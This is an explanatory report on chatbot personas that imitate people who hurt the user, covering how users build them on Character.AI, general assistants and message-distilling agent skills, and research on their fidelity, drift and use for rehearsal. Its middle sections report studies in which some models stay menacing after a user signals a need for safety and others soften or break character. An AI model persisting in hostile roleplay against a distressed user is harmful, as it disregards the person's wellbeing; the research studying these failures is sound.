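# Chatbot personas of people who hurt the user: confrontation, venting and their risks

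## Which personas people build, and for what

Some people set up a chatbot to play a person who has hurt them. A 25-year-old finance student in China, under pressure in her studies, had a chatbot play her PhD supervisor so that she could work out what the supervisor expected of her. A 26-year-old property salesman who had not got over a past relationship made a chatbot of his ex-partner. Both took part in a field study of lonely adults, described in *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). A 14-year-old built "fake friends", a trio who leave the user out, on Character.AI, a platform where users write and share chatbot characters. That example comes from *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of what young users told each other on the platform's official Discord server, a large group-chat forum.

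A persona is the character a chatbot plays, which the user defines with a written description, example dialogue or uploaded records. This report covers personas that imitate a real person who has hurt the user or caused them lasting trouble. It excludes villains from films and games and chatbots of dead relatives. Some cases are borderline. The account of the finance student includes no bad treatment by her supervisor, and the salesman seems to have missed his ex-partner more than he resented them.

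The people imitated include abusers, former partners, bosses, academic advisers, parents and friends. The differences matter mainly because of what contact the user will have with the real person after the chat. A student will see her adviser again next week, and the adviser has power over her degree. An ex-partner may never reply to another message. Contact with an abuser may be dangerous, so for some users the chatbot is the only version of that person they could safely confront.

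A persona of any of these people can serve any of three uses. The first is rehearsal, which means practising a conversation that the user expects to have with the real person. The finance student's chats come close to this, though she was trying to understand her supervisor more than to prepare a speech. The second is venting, which means expressing anger to feel relief, without trying to solve the problem. Some teenagers make what they call "angst bots" partly for this. The third is getting an apology or an explanation that the real person never gave. A reporter for 404 Media tried this with a persona of a date who had stopped texting. The persona replied that it had thought about the reporter a lot and had not known how to face it. The reporter had a hard time seeing how that would help. Other people go further and build replicas of former partners from saved messages, as a man in China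 did according to the newsletter post *Turning Your Ex into AI*.

One person can use personas in several ways. A 14-year-old whom Blake and colleagues quote made characters for roleplay, ranted to them at other times, and sometimes just caused chaos with them. The uses are still worth distinguishing because each depends on a different assumption. Rehearsal helps only if the persona reacts enough like the real person for the practice to carry over. Venting depends on the catharsis hypothesis, the claim that expressing anger reduces it. A user who seeks an apology has to believe that an apology from a machine is worth something, and also risks rumination, which means repeatedly going over a hurt, its causes and its consequences without moving towards a resolution.

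### How a chatbot plays a character

These chatbots run on a large language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what is likely to come next in a piece of writing. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Given half a quarrel, for example, it continues the quarrel. To create a character, the platform places a description before the conversation as part of the prompt (the plain-language instructions that steer the output). The model then continues the whole text as a speaker who fits that description probably would.

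Zheng and colleagues built a website for their study, ChatLab, where users filled in text boxes about themselves and the character they wanted. The site joined the answers into a bulleted prompt, which users could edit, and sent it to one of OpenAI's GPT models. Character.AI required creators to supply a name and an opening message, and let them add a short tagline, a description and a longer definition of how the character should behave.

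In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether all of that text reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character, put the age "21" in a single field of each copy, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right answer and one refused. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more the ages conflicted, the more likely the character was to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

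Although the experiment concerns a trivial fact, it shows that the model's only information about a private individual is what the user typed or uploaded. The model fills the gaps with whatever is common in its training text. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Character.AI user who had specified that a character was shorter than the user. The character kept "towering over" the user anyway, probably because male leads in romance stories so often do. The same can happen with a persona of a former boss. Where the user's description leaves gaps, the model draws on bosses from fiction or from other people's complaints.

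### How common the practice is

Four studies are relevant, but none counts personas of people who hurt the user. Two offer direct evidence because some of the people they describe built personas of people they knew. The other two are much larger but measure only something related.

ChatLab is the closest to a direct observation of the practice. Zheng and colleagues recruited 22 adults in mainland China who scored moderate to high on a loneliness scale, and had them build and talk to chatbots daily for seven to ten days. The participants made 118 personas, which the researchers sorted into five groups by purpose. One group is "stressors", figures who had caused the user pain or trouble. The other four are for emotional reliance (pets, close friends), intellectual conversation, self-discovery and therapeutic support.

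Besides the supervisor and the ex-partner, the paper describes a mother who favours sons over daughters, a persona made by a 20-year-old nursing student with family conflicts. So at least three of the 22 made a persona that fits or nearly fits the definition above. Two others may also fit: a second graduate student made "a supervisor", and a teacher who also reported family conflicts made a chatbot of her father. The supervisor, the ex-partner and the mother each took up only 16% to 18% of their maker's exchanges that week. The finance student spent more time with a chatbot friend, and when she felt lonely she had the chatbot play a little daughter.

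The figure of three in 22 can't be generalized to the wider public, because the researchers chose people for their loneliness, paid them, reminded them every day and encouraged them to be inventive. They also turned away applicants who reported severe mental health conditions, such as those in treatment, which may have excluded some of the people with the most reason to build a persona of an abuser. The study does show that ordinary users with a blank text box, over half of them with little or no experience of language models, come up with this idea on their own.

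Teenagers also build personas of people they know. Blake and colleagues read 4,172 self-introductions on the Discord server and 148 posts in which users under 18 discussed their characters or asked for features, and they identified seven types of character. One type, the Proxy, reflects someone the user knows and serves to act out a relationship, a grievance or an unresolved social situation. Their examples include "fake friends" and "your annoying sister", so a Proxy can be quite mild. Some teenagers also made characters of a crush or a best friend. The paper gives no count for any of the seven types.

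It reports that 59% of the 2,110 users who gave an age under 18 had created at least one character, so the skill is common in that community. However, these were the platform's most enthusiastic users, and the data end in March 2025. Character.AI later announced that it would stop open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025.

The larger counts come from Reddit and from Character.AI's own catalogue. Ma and colleagues collected top-ranking posts and their replies from the main Character.AI forum on Reddit, covering October 2022 to March 2025, and had 22,374 texts after filtering. Three researchers read a random sample of 400 and developed a codebook of motivations, communication, identity and emotion. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the full set. The model labelled 10.67% of the texts "emotional regulation", meaning that the writer used chatbots for emotional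 support, as an outlet for deep feelings or to discuss mental health. It labelled 5.60% "violence play", which covers fights and abusive scenes as well as dominating a character to feel powerful. The paper also reports these shares as 28.55% and 15.00% of a smaller set of roughly 8,400 texts.

The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human judgement on the 400 posts using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.64 for motivations, the part of the codebook that contains both percentages above. It was only 0.49 for emotion, which weakens the paper's results on attachment and embarrassment but does not affect those two percentages. A bigger concern for them is that GPT-4o-mini assigned more motivation codes than people did, 134 against 86. If it did the same on the rest of the posts, both percentages are too high.

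Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected the text that creators had written for 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots. They analysed 2,468 of these in English, made up of the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 picked at random. Two coders, who agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), found violence or abuse in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones.

Their definition was broad, covering slapping and humiliation, but also a character who would kill for the user, and occupations such as serial killer. One popular character, with more than 23 million exchanges, is a partner who yells, slaps and takes his anger out on the user. Another character is an abusive man who hates the user until the user finds a way to make him fall in love. Such plots are familiar from romance fiction, and Julia Kieserman, who led the work, says in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy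 in the Age of AI Companions* that the platform's chatbots generally look more like fan fiction than a substitute for companionship.

None of these percentages measure the share of users who confront someone from their own lives. Much of the material is openly fictional. Characters from existing games, series and books made up 39% of Kieserman's popular sample and 57% of the random one. Ma's example of violence play is a user who answers a looming, smirking character by turning his blood into dishwasher liquid. A post about emotional regulation could concern a persona of an abusive father or a comforting cartoon animal, and the codebook has no label to separate them. One user in Ma's data cried after a roleplay in which a cheating partner turned cruel, but the post as quoted doesn't show whether that partner was modelled on a real one.

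Where the researchers looked also affects what they found. Kieserman and colleagues collected only characters that anyone could open without an account, which excludes those set to private, as a persona of a named ex-partner is likely to be. Some such personas will have been public because that was the default, and these could be in the random sample of 1,000. They would hardly ever appear among the popular characters, which had a median of about 29 million exchanges, compared with 796 in the random sample. Reddit has a different bias, because people choose whether to post there and what to admit. Embarrassment was a theme in Ma's data, and users wrote that they used invented names in case someone they knew saw their chats. Forum members also favour posts that entertain them, and a long argument with a chatbot version of one's mother may not be entertaining to others.

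The published shares may also be undercounts, because a user can confront someone without writing a new character. Anyone who has lived with a violent partner can open the ready-made one with 23 million exchanges and treat him as the man they knew, and a coder would see the same character description. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' data uses chatbots to replay situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, and credits this with better ways of coping, but doesn't say in the quoted post whose part the chatbot takes. The published shares therefore can't be treated as an upper or lower bound. To get a real estimate, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of chatbot users whether any character they talk to stands for someone they know, and what that person did to them.

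## How a user turns a real person into a chatbot

A user can fill in a character form, give a general assistant a plain instruction, answer guided questions, or have software write the persona from saved messages. These methods differ in who writes the description the model follows, how long it can be, and who else can see it.

### The character form

In 2025, Kieserman and colleagues recorded that Character.AI's form for creating a chatbot required a name of up to 20 characters and an opening message, called the greeting, of up to 4,096. The greeting sets the scene and mood before the user types anything. For example, a persona of a former boss could open by asking why the user is late again.

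The optional fields vary widely in size. The tagline, which mainly helps other users find the chatbot, can be up to 50 characters long. The description can be up to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The definition can be up to 32,000, enough for a long backstory, instructions on how the chatbot talks, and pages of sample dialogue or real messages. Some users are satisfied with a short description. Ma and colleagues quote one user who tries to fill all 500 characters with personality, abilities and traits, and is delighted with the resulting roleplay.

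The form also had a visibility setting. Only the maker can open a private character, while anyone with the link can open an unlisted one. Public was the default, so if a user wrote a persona of an ex-partner and left the setting alone, strangers could find the character, read its description and talk to it. A separate checkbox kept the definition private but left the character open to everyone.

A keyword filter rejected some slurs and profanity, though not reliably. Someone who wants a persona to repeat an abuser's actual insults may be unable to enter them in the form.

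### A plain instruction to a general assistant

With an assistant such as ChatGPT, the user opens an ordinary chat, with no form to fill in, and describes whom the assistant should play, in what situation and how. Stefano Nicoletti, a doctoral candidate interviewed in U-Today's *Using ChatGPT as a training buddy to defend a PhD thesis*, prepared for his defence by telling ChatGPT about the setting and how a committee behaves. *Train An AI Twin to Practice Difficult Human Conversations* describes a man who was about to negotiate his salary. He had the assistant play both himself and his boss, and varied how open or hostile the boss was to a raise.

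Neither man was dealing with someone who had hurt him, as far as these accounts show, but the method would be the same. The user can change the simulated person's temper with one sentence, and the assistant can drop the role to comment on the conversation, both of which are awkward on a character platform. In the salary example, the assistant pointed out when the man had failed to set out next steps. The chat also stays out of any public catalogue. But the user starts with an empty text box, and a request as short as "be my boss" tells the model almost nothing about the person it is meant to play.

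### Guided questions

With other tools, the user answers questions about the relationship, and the tool writes the persona from the answers. ChatLab, the research website where the finance student built a persona of her supervisor, worked partly in this way. *create-ex*, by the developer eramabb8026, uses only three questions to create a persona of an ex-girlfriend. The user gives a nickname, then one sentence of basic facts, such as how long the couple were together, how they met, when they broke up and what she does, and then one sentence about her personality. The sample answer for personality lists a Myers-Briggs type, a star sign, "clingy" and a habit of bringing up old arguments.

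The user only has to enter a nickname. The software turns any labels the user adds into rules for how the chatbot behaves. Some labels carry much more information than others. For example, saying that an ex brought up old arguments describes her own behaviour, while saying that she is a Gemini only leads the model to what people have written about Geminis in general.

Some guided products ask about an ex without playing one, so the user has no persona to confront. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested overit, an app that holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes. The chatbot has the former partner's first name and the date of the breakup. It asks what happened and what the user concluded from it, questions those conclusions, suggests other interpretations and ends with a summary.

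### Distillation from saved records

The fourth route began with Colleague.skill, a half-joke about office life that a developer using the name titanwings published on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. A user gave it a departing colleague's chat logs, work documents and emails, and it produced a replica with the colleague's knowledge, manner and ways of avoiding blame. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), the project received more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in five days. Other developers soon applied the idea to ex-partners, bosses and academic supervisors.

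A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when it needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and the ex-partner tools run in Claude Code, its coding agent. The developer of *Ex-Partner.skill* credits Colleague.skill with the two-part design. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the original project's technical report, describes one part for what the colleague knows and how they work, and another for how they communicate. The ex-partner version replaces the work part with a memory of the relationship.

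There are several ex-partner versions. One by therealXiaomanChu had 5,317 stars about a month after its release, according to SourcePulse's *ex-skill*. Stars show how many people noticed a project but are weak evidence of how many used it to build a chatbot of an ex.

The instruction file that eramabb8026 published lays out the whole process. After the three questions, the software asks for source material. It accepts exported WeChat logs, text messages, social media posts, screenshots and pasted text, and on a Mac it can read the message database directly if the user grants access. From a folder of photos it takes the dates in the image files to build a timeline. (Whether a user may lawfully upload another person's messages is a matter for the section on privacy.)

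The agent then goes through everything twice. On the first pass, it looks for shared history, including the timeline, routines, her preferences and how the couple fought. On the second, it looks for how she wrote, what triggered her emotions and how she behaved in the relationship. The user sees a five-to-eight-line summary of each pass and can ask for changes before the agent saves the files.

The persona file has five layers: hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns and relationship behaviour. When the user sends a message, the instructions tell the model to first use the persona to decide whether the person would answer at all, and in what mood. The model then looks for relevant memories and writes the reply in the person's style. The hard rules override anything that conflicts with them. In the sample chats for *Ex-Partner.skill*, a user writes late at night that they miss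 the ex. The persona replies with an ellipsis and tells the user to get some sleep.

"Distillation" is a slightly misleading name for this, because in machine learning it usually means training a smaller model on a larger model's output. Here the agent condenses the records into written notes, and the same general model follows them without further training. The notes are much like a long Character.AI definition, except that software drafted them from real messages.

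The persona therefore depends heavily on which records the user uploads. ara.so's *Trending-skills ex-skill-distill* (2026), a guide to therealXiaomanChu's version, ranks late-night chats first, records of fights second and everyday messages last. If the persona seems generic, the guide recommends adding more fights and late-night conversations. *colleague-skill* (2026), from the original project, which was renamed Distilly in August 2026, gives more balanced advice. It recommends a complete chat history covering a long period, ideally with both conflict and making up. Someone who wants to confront an ex may well upload only the worst arguments, and the agent would then have no evidence of how that person behaved on an ordinary day or made peace.

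According to the ara.so guide, a user can also create a working persona without records, from a single paragraph of description. Zhang reports in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* that users also add memories by hand, such as trips, eating habits, anniversaries and past arguments. A replica can therefore be based on anything from three years of messages to one person's account of a breakup.

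### Steering the persona once it talks

The first version often gets something wrong. Users have found ways to correct it, mostly by changing the text that the model continues.

On Character.AI, a user can rewrite the character's reply. The conversation then continues as if the character had written the new version, and later replies tend to follow its tone. One user in Ma and colleagues' data edits replies slightly towards what they want and finds that the next one comes closer. Users can also swipe for another reply to the same message. Another user tells the character mid-scene to stop doing something, then deletes the instruction so that the story reads without a break.

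Sample dialogue gives the model a way of speaking to copy. One forum user got the best results from it, and found that using a real person's quotes made the chatbot version of him "kind of a menace at times". The user's own messages have a similar effect, and another forum user warned that anyone who writes only single sentences should expect single sentences back.

Forgetting takes more work to fix. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the earliest messages in a long chat may drop out, and it can also fail to use details that are still there. GPT-4o-mini labelled 23% of the forum texts as being about whether a chatbot kept track of the context, a category that includes memory loss, contradictions and illogical replies, compared with only 6% about training a character to behave correctly. A user who wants a hostile persona has to keep restoring the hostility. One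 user wrote a summary every four messages to remind a character that it was "not supposed to be nice to me".

In the ex-partner tools, the user can correct the chatbot by objecting, "She wouldn't do that." The agent works out whether the mistake concerns a memory or the ex-partner's personality, then adds a correction to the file. According to Zhou and colleagues, each correction of behaviour records the scene, the wrong reaction and the right one. The software keeps old versions, so the user can undo a correction.

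All these techniques bring the persona closer to what the user expects. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build the editor's bias into the persona and make disputed points look settled. That risk seems especially high after a painful relationship, when the user may be least able to judge what the other person would have said.

### A worked example: the harsh thesis adviser

People do make personas of academic advisers, but mostly to get guidance from them. City News Service mentions Mentor.skill, which reproduced supervisors' terse feedback under deadline pressure. Agent Skills Finder's *distill-mentor* (2026) describes a tool that works from public papers, talks and web pages, so it suits well-known academics best. The tool can also give criticism in the adviser's style. The demonstration persona in Tessl's *wang-lao-shi-demo* is a computer science professor who teaches by asking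 questions. It draws mainly on private WeChat messages and emails, and its maker notes that some personality entries are only students' impressions.

None of these shows the description a student would write in order to confront an adviser, so the description and replies below are invented. The student sends the same message each time: "Chapter three will be two weeks late. I had to redo the interviews." Each row adds a line to the description from the row above.

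| Line added to the description | Likely effect on the reply | What the model still has to make up |
|---|---|---|
| You are Professor Holt. You supervise my doctoral thesis in sociology. | "Thank you for letting me know. How did the new interviews go?" | Her whole temperament. The model falls back on a typical, polite professor. |
| You are harsh. | "This is unacceptable. I expected far better planning from a doctoral student, and I am deeply disappointed." | What her harshness looks like. The model uses a stock strict teacher. |
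| You write one or two short sentences, with no greeting or thanks. | "Unacceptable. Plan better." | What she actually objects to. |
| When I give a reason for a delay, you ignore it and ask for the new date. | "Which date?" | How she reacts to anything other than a delay. |
| In March you told the whole group that my chapter was a waste of your time. | No change here, but the student can now bring up the incident. | Why she said it, and whether she regrets it. |
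| You do not apologise unless I prove that you got a fact wrong. | No change here. If the student says the remark was humiliating, the reply might be "The chapter was not ready." | What the real adviser would do if the student confronted her. |

The whole description fits into Character.AI's 500-character field. It would also work as the opening instruction to a general assistant.

"You are harsh" makes a big difference but contains little information, since a harsh adviser might shout, mock or stop answering emails. The line about delays is much more useful because it ties a reaction to a situation. Agent Skills Finder's *ex skill* gives similar advice for ex-partners, treating "caring but avoidant" as a weak description and recommending that the user state when the person replies quickly and when they go silent.

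The line about March gives the model only the student's version of an event. If asked for a reason, the persona might mention a bad week, high standards or a grudge. Any of these could sound plausible, but the model would have invented it.

The line about apologies largely determines how the confrontation ends. Without it, the persona may well apologize as soon as the student mentions being hurt, whereas with it the persona will probably refuse, at least until the instruction's effect weakens in a long chat. Either way, the outcome depends on what the student typed or left out, and gives them no information about Professor Holt.

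The student could improve the persona by adding several of the adviser's real emails as sample dialogue, so that the model could imitate her phrasing and perhaps her usual complaints. But if the student has never confronted her, the emails can't show how she would respond.

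## How closely the chatbot resembles the person

A persona can be wrong because the description doesn't match the person, or because the chatbot doesn't follow the description. Nobody seems to have compared a persona of someone who hurt the user with the real person, so the evidence on both problems is indirect. It comes from chatbots of the dead, imitations of volunteers, survey experiments and fictional villains.

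### A description from one side

A user describes the person from memory and knows mainly how that person treated them. The student in the example above may remember Professor Holt's remark in March far better than a dozen uneventful meetings.

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how users handle differences between the chatbot and the person. Its 26 interviewees, all in China, had talked to a chatbot of a dead person, usually a relative, for at least a month. One woman told the chatbot warm stories about her grandmother and left out anything shameful. Another, whose chatbot of her father sounded wrong, corrected it with "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose chatbot of his uncle kept forgetting things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age. Over time, the interviewees' picture of the dead person tended to become kinder.

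A user making a chatbot of someone who hurt them could easily give it a one-sided record, such as by uploading only the fights. A user who still loves an ex-partner might instead leave out the worst parts.

### Sounding like the person

Basing the chatbot on the person's real messages avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. Language models copy the writing fairly well, but the messages show how the person wrote to one recipient, usually with time to choose their words, and not how they think or what they say when accused face to face.

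In *IMPersona* (2025), 114 people judged 12 imitations of real individuals. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the models worked from each individual's text messages and chatted with people who knew that individual. The best version, which the researchers had trained further and given a memory system, passed as the real person 44.44% of the time. Even family members fell for imitations. The best version that used prompting alone passed 25% of the time, and this figure is more relevant because the ex-partner tools also leave the model itself unchanged. The suggested topics included whether a hot dog is a sandwich, which an imitation could discuss well without any information about how the person reacts to an accusation.

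A more recent system did better without further training. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an imitation of the paper's lead author, based on ten years of personal messages. Judges picked it as the author more often than they picked human impersonators, but less often than they picked the real author. Most groups of judges relied on only four kinds of clue: word choice, small typing habits, and signs of how conscientious and how outgoing the writer was.

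The system was recognizable because it exaggerated the author's style. A persona of an ex-partner could have a similar problem. If the ex-partner sometimes replied with an ellipsis and the chatbot does so constantly, the result is a caricature even though every detail comes from the real messages.

### Predicting what the person would say

A user preparing for a confrontation needs to know what the other person would say, not just how they would phrase it. The closest experiments use "digital twins", which are models given a lot of information about one person and then asked to answer new survey questions as that person.

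In a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, summarized in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins with access to interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers at 86% of the people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers calculate this score by asking people the same questions again two weeks later, then dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The score is therefore not the share of answers the twins got right. In tests on Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 responses per person, twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

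Much of a digital twin's accuracy comes from what people have in common. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for twins with rich personal data and 0.746 for twins with only demographic information, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The personal data made the twins better at capturing how people differ from one another, but the correlation remained modest. The twins also varied less than the real people did.

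*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested something closer to a user uploading messages, because the models had to infer people's personalities from their own writing. Most predictions stayed near the population average or the model's default prediction for people in general. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

This is the stock-character problem again, and it affects even well-documented people. A model might predict many of Professor Holt's opinions from her age and job, but it is likely to do worse where she is unusual, and her unusual behaviour may be what upset the student. People also answer surveys without the pressure of a dispute. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) found that models' behaviour in disputes diverged from people's.

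### Playing someone unpleasant

Models also follow descriptions of unpleasant people less faithfully. Yi, Jiang and colleagues measured this in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) with a test called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor, then continued the story. A language model scored each inconsistency with the character's traits from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

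The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The scoring starts at 5, subtracts half the total of the marks and a tenth of the worst mark, and adds 0.15 for each turn of dialogue. The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is consistent across models but not huge. For replies of equal length, it amounts to roughly one extra minor slip per character. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are probably better stand-ins for a selfish boss or ex-partner than a villain like Joffrey is.

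The kind of mistake a model makes may matter more than its score. Yi and colleagues report that models often replace manipulation with open aggression, though they give only one worked example. In that scene, two scheming rulers test each other with charm and deception. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout and shove, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, had them keep trying to outwit each other. If an ex-partner controlled the user through charm and guilt, a persona that shouts would be hostile but not much like the ex, and it might be easier to stand up to.

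The paper attributes models' weakness at playing villains to safety training, which teaches them to be honest and considerate. Its ranking supports this only in part. The Claude models, which it describes as strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came last.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested five open models on 211 characters, and all five played the immoral characters worse than the moral ones. They also compared a model before and after the later stage of its alignment training, the stage that shapes its values and manners. Its fidelity score for immoral characters fell from 13.44 to 7.01, while its score for moral ones rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67.

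Jun and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a character came from a famous work or was newly invented. This is encouraging for personas of private individuals, whom the model has never read about. But each profile in the experiment had about 550 to 620 words and well over 100 facts, far more than fits in Character.AI's short description field.

Besides being too polite, a hostile persona can break character or keep going when the user needs it to stop. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play a menacing game character opposite simulated players. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations, especially when players tried to leave the scene or step outside the roleplay. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B stayed menacing when the player signalled a need for safety, in 58% and 62% of conversations respectively. The researchers were searching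 for situations that make models fail, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, given the same description of an abuser, one platform's chatbot could drop the persona while another's stays hostile after the user needs it to stop.

### Drift in long conversations

A persona that starts out accurate can fade as the conversation goes on. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The conversations lasted 28 turns, half of them the student's, and a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders of the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

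Reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. When the researchers reinserted the whole description at three fixed points, the final average was 13.2. It was 18.9 with the best method, in which a second model compared recent replies with the earliest ones and wrote a specific correction. A user who tells a persona "She wouldn't do that" is making a similar correction.

A persona can drift even while its description is still in the model's memory. The dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) were well within the models' length limits, yet the characters' personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona. A harsh persona would therefore become more like a polite assistant. Professor Holt, for example, might begin with "Which date?" and end up asking how the student is coping.

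*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models in their ordinary assistant role. The models stayed close to that role when the simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems. Moving away from the assistant role doesn't bring a model closer to Professor Holt, so a persona in a heated confrontation could resemble neither the assistant nor him.

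None of these drift experiments paired a hostile persona with an angry user. The user's accusations might help keep the model in its role, or their distress might make its replies more sympathetic.

### What the errors mean for each use

The errors matter most for rehearsal. If the persona gives in after two messages, the student practises an argument that she always wins, and may go into the real meeting with false confidence. A caricature could prepare her for insults when the real adviser would change the subject, or persuade her that there is no point in talking.

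A caricature also tends to confirm the user's worst view of the person. For example, a user writes that an ex-partner never cared, and the persona then says so in what sounds like the ex-partner's voice. This can feel like a confession, although the chatbot has only repeated the user's belief. An apology or explanation from the persona can mislead in the same way.

Venting probably requires the least accuracy, since the persona only has to resemble the person enough for the user to feel angry with it. All of this is inferred from how the models behave, because the experiments didn't observe users confronting the real person.

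### When feeling right may be enough

For some users, a persona that feels right may be enough, even if it is inaccurate. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* with 16 people who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot that spoke as the dead person and about 20 minutes with one that spoke about that person. GPT-4 wrote the replies from the participant's description, and a researcher checked each one before sending it.

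The participants cared more about tone and wording than about facts. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman said talking to the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad".

Wording probably also matters for personas of people who did harm. A single typical phrase could make a persona of an abuser feel real, and an out-of-character "sweetie" could ruin the resemblance. One participant, whose grandmother had talked at her instead of with her, found that the third-person version captured this better because it delivered monologues. She felt recognition more than comfort. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a persona can fit a difficult relationship without being pleasant.

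The comfort is less likely to carry over. Most participants wanted warmth from someone they had loved, which models provide easily. A user confronting an abuser may need the persona to stay cold, which models do less reliably, or may want remorse that the real person never showed. An apologetic reply may then feel best but be the least accurate. The study also covered only single sessions in which a human checked every message, so it can't show what happens after weeks of private use.

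How closely the chatbot needs to resemble the person also depends on whether the user will have contact with them again. The real Professor Holt can contradict her chatbot at the next meeting, which a dead grandmother can't do. Emotional fit could therefore be enough for a user who will never speak to the person again and only wants to say what they couldn't say before.

Even then, accuracy may matter later. Some of the people Li and Lan interviewed found that new "memories" from the chatbot had started to blur with real ones. That may be harmless for a grieving grandchild, but a person who might one day have to give evidence about an abuser has a strong reason to keep them separate.

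## Rehearsing a conversation with someone the user must still face

A student who rehearses a conversation with a chatbot version of her adviser will soon have to say something similar to the real adviser. No published trial appears to have followed people who practised with a persona of someone who hurt them through to a conversation with that person. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments with systems for practising salary negotiations, everyday arguments, counselling and medicine.

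### Why practice should help

Rehearsal can help the user find the right words. Harriet Hodgson-Grove, a partner at an accountancy firm, says in ICAEW's *How to practise difficult conversations with AI* (2026) that rehearsing such conversations in an AI's voice mode helps her think through how to phrase things clearly. Practice also brings out objections early, so the student can work out at home how to answer "The chapter was not ready" instead of hearing it for the first time in her adviser's office.

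Repetition may also make the conversation less frightening. This idea comes from exposure therapy, in which a therapist gradually and repeatedly exposes a person to what they fear. *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2025) used chatbots to play the other people in feared social situations. Ten users became less anxious and less inclined to avoid people after six days of use, but the group was too small to show how much of the change came from the chatbots. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang and Hong, 2026) instead used a model to write personalized scenes for the user to imagine. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety tried it, and the scenes stayed within their "window of tolerance", causing some distress without overwhelming them.

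For practice to work, the chatbot has to resist about as much as a real person would, and the user has to learn what went wrong and try again. Trying again is easy because the user can restart the argument at any time. Researchers have had to work harder on realistic resistance and good feedback.

### Two early systems

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a practice system built on GPT-4 and a theory of conflict. The theory sorts what people say into appeals to interests (what each side wants or worries about), rights (rules and fairness) and power (threats). In an invented example, a doctoral adviser withdraws a student's paper from a conference. The student calls this a betrayal after a year of work, the adviser claims the final decision as senior author, and the student threatens to warn new students about the adviser. Both have appealed to rights and power without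 asking what the other needs. The theory recommends returning to interests.

When the researchers simply told GPT-4 to play an opponent, it gave in too soon. Two of them ranked its replies against the full system's without knowing which was which. A version that always ranked first would score 1. The two versions scored about the same in the first three messages (0.60 and 0.58), but in the last three the simple version fell to 0.29 and the full system rose to 0.82. The full system chose a strategy for each reply and estimated how close the quarrel was to a resolution, so the character gave way only after several constructive messages. Most people would also give a general assistant a simple instruction, and the first few replies may not reveal that the character gives in too soon.

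All forty people in the trial watched a four-minute video on the theory and received a list of strategies. Half also practised with the system, which gave them feedback. Everyone then argued by text about a new scenario with a researcher who didn't know who had practised. Those who had practised used threats or coercion 1.0 times on average, compared with 2.9 in the other group, and appealed to interests 3.0 times, compared with 1.5.

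That is a large difference for a session of at most 25 minutes. However, the comparison group didn't practise at all, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the feedback or the extra time. The researcher also followed the theory by softening when a participant kept cooperating, which a real adviser might not do.

*IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the personas described in earlier sections because its chatbot played people from the participants' own lives, such as a boss. It taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. The user describes the facts, expresses feelings, asserts a request, reinforces it by giving the other person a reason to agree, and negotiates if necessary, while staying mindful and confident.

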